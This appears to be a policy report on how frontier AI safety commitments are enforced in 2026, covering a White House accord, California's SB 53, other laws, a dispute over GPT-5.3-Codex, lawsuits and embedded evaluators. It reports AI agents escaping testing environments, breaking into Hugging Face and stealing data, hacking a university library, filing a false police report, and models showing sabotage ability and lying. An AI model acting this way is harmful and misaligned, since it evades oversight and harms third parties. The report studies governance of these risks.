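Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the companies did not define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the gap is real. One developer could give a team of specialists six months and access to its unreleased models, while another could pay the firm that designed its controls to spend a week confirming that they exist. Both could report that an independent evaluator had assessed their controls.

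Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer, state what they left out and have someone else review the quality of their work. These are ordinary requirements in financial auditing. Without them, a company can exclude the parts that might go badly from its audit, much as clinical trial researchers once chose which outcomes to report.

#### Who checks

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump defended this approach by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

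Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave it a qualified welcome. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Other experts were more doubtful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. The accord may therefore change little at the most careful signatories. xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful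 safety team, would have to do more to meet it.

Trump soon created a "Super Intelligence Force" to follow up. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that in mid-October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

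The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule that it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company will do | Could an outsider tell if it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
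| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if it names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if it publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Hardly, since it promises only to aim |

The dates turn parts of a vague accord into milestones, two of which should be easy to check within weeks. But a company can meet every deadline without an auditor examining anything, because the schedule sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies also write the internal standards against which their boards will review them. OpenAI may already have met the deadline for hiring an auditor, if the assessors it brought in during November count, but nobody has the stated authority to decide whether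 they do.

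## Laws and outside auditors that hold developers to their published frameworks

Unlike the White House accord, California's SB 53 has penalties and an enforcer. Since January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. However, SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so developers still write the rules that the state enforces.

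### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The law's main duties apply to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

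In the framework, the company has to describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally, among other subjects. It also has to meet several deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | Once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release |
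| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Breaking these rules carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

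Outsiders will rarely see a breach inside a company. The law therefore protects employees who work on safety risks when they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law.

SB 53 would have settled part of the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released three weeks before its model card. The law now requires a developer to publish its report by the time it makes a model available to others, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google did say it wanted feedback, but the company would struggle to describe a free app open to everyone as mainly an evaluation.

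The law also sets a numerical threshold for what counts as a "frontier" model, the point in dispute with GPT-4.1. A model qualifies if its training used enough computing power, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. Developers seldom publish that figure, so outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a model qualifies. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, taking into account whether people outside the company can verify which models meet it.

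### What a developer can still change

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 30%. The company raises the limit to 40% on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It must publish a report on the model that day, but has until 31 March to publish and explain the new limit. The company has arguably followed its framework throughout.

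If the developer claimed on 2 March that it had complied with its framework, while the public could see only the old version, the attorney general could call the claim misleading. The deadline is still looser than the rule in Anthropic's early policies, which required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

The law requires developers to justify a change to their framework, but it sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has to approve the change. Developers also don't have to measure later versions of the framework against the first one, whereas the Department of Defense must measure a weapon against its original baseline.

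Still, the rule makes it much riskier for a developer to quietly redefine a commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its two limits on model scores without mentioning it in its change log. Under SB 53, it would have had to justify any material modification, and leaving out the most important change would be hard to defend.

Developers also have some say over when they owe the public a report, because each describes in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations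 applied. It later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but her only evidence is the timing and the scores.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. The European Union's AI Act is binding too, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

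| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in revenue | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Notice of a changed framework | To the public within 30 days, with reasons | The same | Under the code, to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
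| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

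For a company with $30 billion in revenue, a 3% fine under the EU's law would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's law also covers models trained with a tenth of the computing power that California's law requires, and it has no minimum revenue.

A company that signs the code gives its full framework to the EU's regulator, the AI Office, but publishes only a summary, and only where this helps to manage the risks. A developer could loosen a rule that the public had never seen, but the AI Office would receive the new text within days and could ask about it.

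Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The audits should help with the problem COMPare found in medical journals, where the original targets were on record but few people had a duty to check them.

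However, an audit is only as demanding as the rules it checks. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its compliance document to be easy to follow, so she says an auditor would probably find that the company had complied.

The state laws may not last. Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it proposed no federal safety framework requirements to replace them.

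### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) called the case a possible first test of the law.

The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might disable the systems that monitor it. Three passages in the Preparedness Framework deal with this danger. Two of them mention long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction:

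| Part of the framework | What it contains |
|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, list of safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use |
| High cybersecurity, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its management of every other risk |
| Long-range autonomy, possible response | If a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area, require a safeguards report on misalignment |

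OpenAI interpreted the rule as requiring these safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the rule's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a future version. OpenAI believed that the model lacked long-range autonomy and that it had therefore not broken the rule.

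The Midas Project argued that High cyber capability was enough to trigger safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the text was clear. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling it ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". A commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, without mentioning a second condition.

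The watchdog's reading is better because the condition about autonomy appears where OpenAI explains the risk, but not in its list of requirements. OpenAI also listed a lack of autonomy among the arguments that staff could make in a safeguards report. This suggests that staff were supposed to make that argument in the report, not skip the report because they already believed the argument. The separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI's reading some support, since it could mean that autonomy is what makes the report necessary.

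Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model was autonomous. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Some of the evidence suggested that the model was autonomous. In its own simulated attacks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

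OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

The safeguards were not ready. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. But it said the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, so the practical danger may have been small.

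Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and explaining why, which the law allows. Instead, it disclosed its interpretation in a note near the end of the system card and left the framework unchanged, so a reader who consulted only the framework would not have known about the extra condition.

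The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has not announced any finding or penalty over the release, so the public still doesn't know which reading the state would accept. SB 53 doesn't let outsiders take the question to court themselves.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI designates it as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would still guide how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

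OpenAI had practical reasons for having two documents. The laws define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework and apply only above certain levels of computing power. The EU also expects developers to cover dangers that OpenAI had stopped tracking, such as manipulation. But the company did not carry over some of its firmest promises:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
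|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, four kinds of weapon, manipulation, loss of control |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
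| Rule at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No specific duty to halt; no release if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" |
| High cyber capability and misalignment | Safeguards for large-scale internal use | No equivalent rule |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm and smaller disasters, but it commits OpenAI to fewer specific actions. The new document omits the clause that the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint was based on, so a watchdog could not use it to make the same complaint. When Astra reached the Critical level that September, only the other framework contained the instruction to halt development.

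SB 53 may still apply to the Preparedness Framework in two ways. First, the attorney general could argue that it is a framework under the law whatever OpenAI calls it, because the definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. That would be difficult to argue, since OpenAI has publicly designated a different document. The second and firmer basis is the law's ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, it could be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to be honest about the older document, even if it has no duty to follow it.

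#### OpenAI's request to California

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Most of the law's definition of these incidents depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company and steals data without hurting anyone can fall outside all of these categories.

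On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wants the law to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, and it wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had once opposed the law and that no other major developer had called for changes to it.

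The request was useful, but OpenAI defined an incident narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An escaped agent that only used someone else's computers to do its work might not count. One that took over OpenAI's own systems would not count either, because OpenAI is not a third party. The request for stronger protections would cover some of this ground, but a general duty to protect systems doesn't require anyone to tell the public when the protection has failed.

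### Lawsuits over deception and unfair practices

States can also enforce a company's promises through older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Tesla owners also relied on, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It applies to any statement a company makes to the public, including those in voluntary policies and blog posts.

California opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs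 that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The omission is a sign of how little SB 53 covered before OpenAI's proposed changes. The Unfair Competition Law also has a different scale of penalties, at up to $2,500 per violation. California courts have counted each deceptive message or each victim as a separate violation, so the total can far exceed $1 million. A nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to remove the danger, which a fine would not do.

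Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had sued a few days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of unfair practices. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

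The nonprofits have a harder case to make than the state. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to stop an industry's research when legislators have chosen to require disclosure instead. But even if the court never orders a halt, the suit could produce internal documents on whether the companies followed their own rules.

Other authorities are using similar laws. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 over what it called deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT. The case is about harms such as self-harm and addiction. Duball mentions reports of a growing Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

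Deception law punishes a company for saying one thing and doing another, so a developer can protect itself by openly dropping the promise. Anthropic published its withdrawal of its commitment to pause, so it would be hard to accuse the company of deception about that commitment from then on, though someone might still challenge what employees had said about it earlier.

### Assessors inside the companies

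Courts usually get involved long after a release. Assessors who work inside a company can examine a decision while the company is making it, and can see evidence the company would never publish.

Outside testers used to get much less. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It found the model better at sabotage than its predecessors, averaging 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but rarely deceptive. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. Both findings were valuable, but OpenAI decided how to summarise them in its system card and what they meant for the release.

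Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements in the autumn of 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

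Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It is much broader than the outside review in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which is required only for heavily redacted reports on certain models. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

Assessors with this access could answer questions that outsiders have been unable to answer, such as when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection and whether its security met the old standard on that day. They could also have checked how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex and what the company knew about the model's autonomy. They could have told OpenAI before the release that its reading of the disputed clause was doubtful, and later told the public, though they could not have settled what the clause meant.

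These limits matter most when an assessor's findings are critical. If OpenAI asks for a delay and the assessor agrees, a critical report could appear after people have used the model for months. An assessment's scope can also exclude the riskiest work, such as the internal tests during which OpenAI's agents escaped. METR is assessing two competitors that have secrets to protect from each other, so it will have to be careful about what its staff can share.

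Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The METR staff have similar access but less power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does, while METR is a nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to be there. If METR found a model too dangerous to release, it could tell the public, but Anthropic's leaders would still decide whether to release it.

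### Whether legal force leads companies to promise less

Gallagher argues that companies respond to binding rules by putting as little as possible into the documents they cover. Her main example is Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not subject to SB 53.

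OpenAI's second framework fits the same pattern. A company lawyer has reason to prefer "acceptable levels" of risk to a duty to halt, because a prosecutor would find the vaguer wording harder to enforce. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today the attorney general could bring that case with little more than the framework and the document reporting the score, whereas a company with no number in its framework would be much less exposed to such a case.

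But the law can't explain most of the retreat. OpenAI dropped its limits on model scores in April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53. Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's policy in February 2025, mainly because he thought the old commitments were unworkable. The companies also kept their voluntary policies when they published the ones the law required, so the law didn't take those promises away from the public, though it didn't make them enforceable either.

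The laws have widened developers' commitments in some areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the framework it wrote to comply with the laws covers manipulation, as well as loss of control and much smaller disasters. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no thresholds for it. A legal minimum matters most for the least careful developers, because a company that would otherwise have published nothing now has to write a framework, follow it and explain its changes.

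The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Gallagher's claim. Legal force seems to lead companies to split their promises between two documents and put the most specific ones in the document that is harder to enforce. Only two clear examples exist so far, and each company also had an ordinary reason to write a document that matched the law's definitions.

Higher fines alone would not solve this, since they would give developers even more reason to word their frameworks vaguely. Gallagher suggests letting an independent body write minimum standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American companies' financial reporting, overseen by a federal regulator. The AI policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators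 shouldn't write the technical rules, but she objects to letting the companies that have to follow the rules write them.
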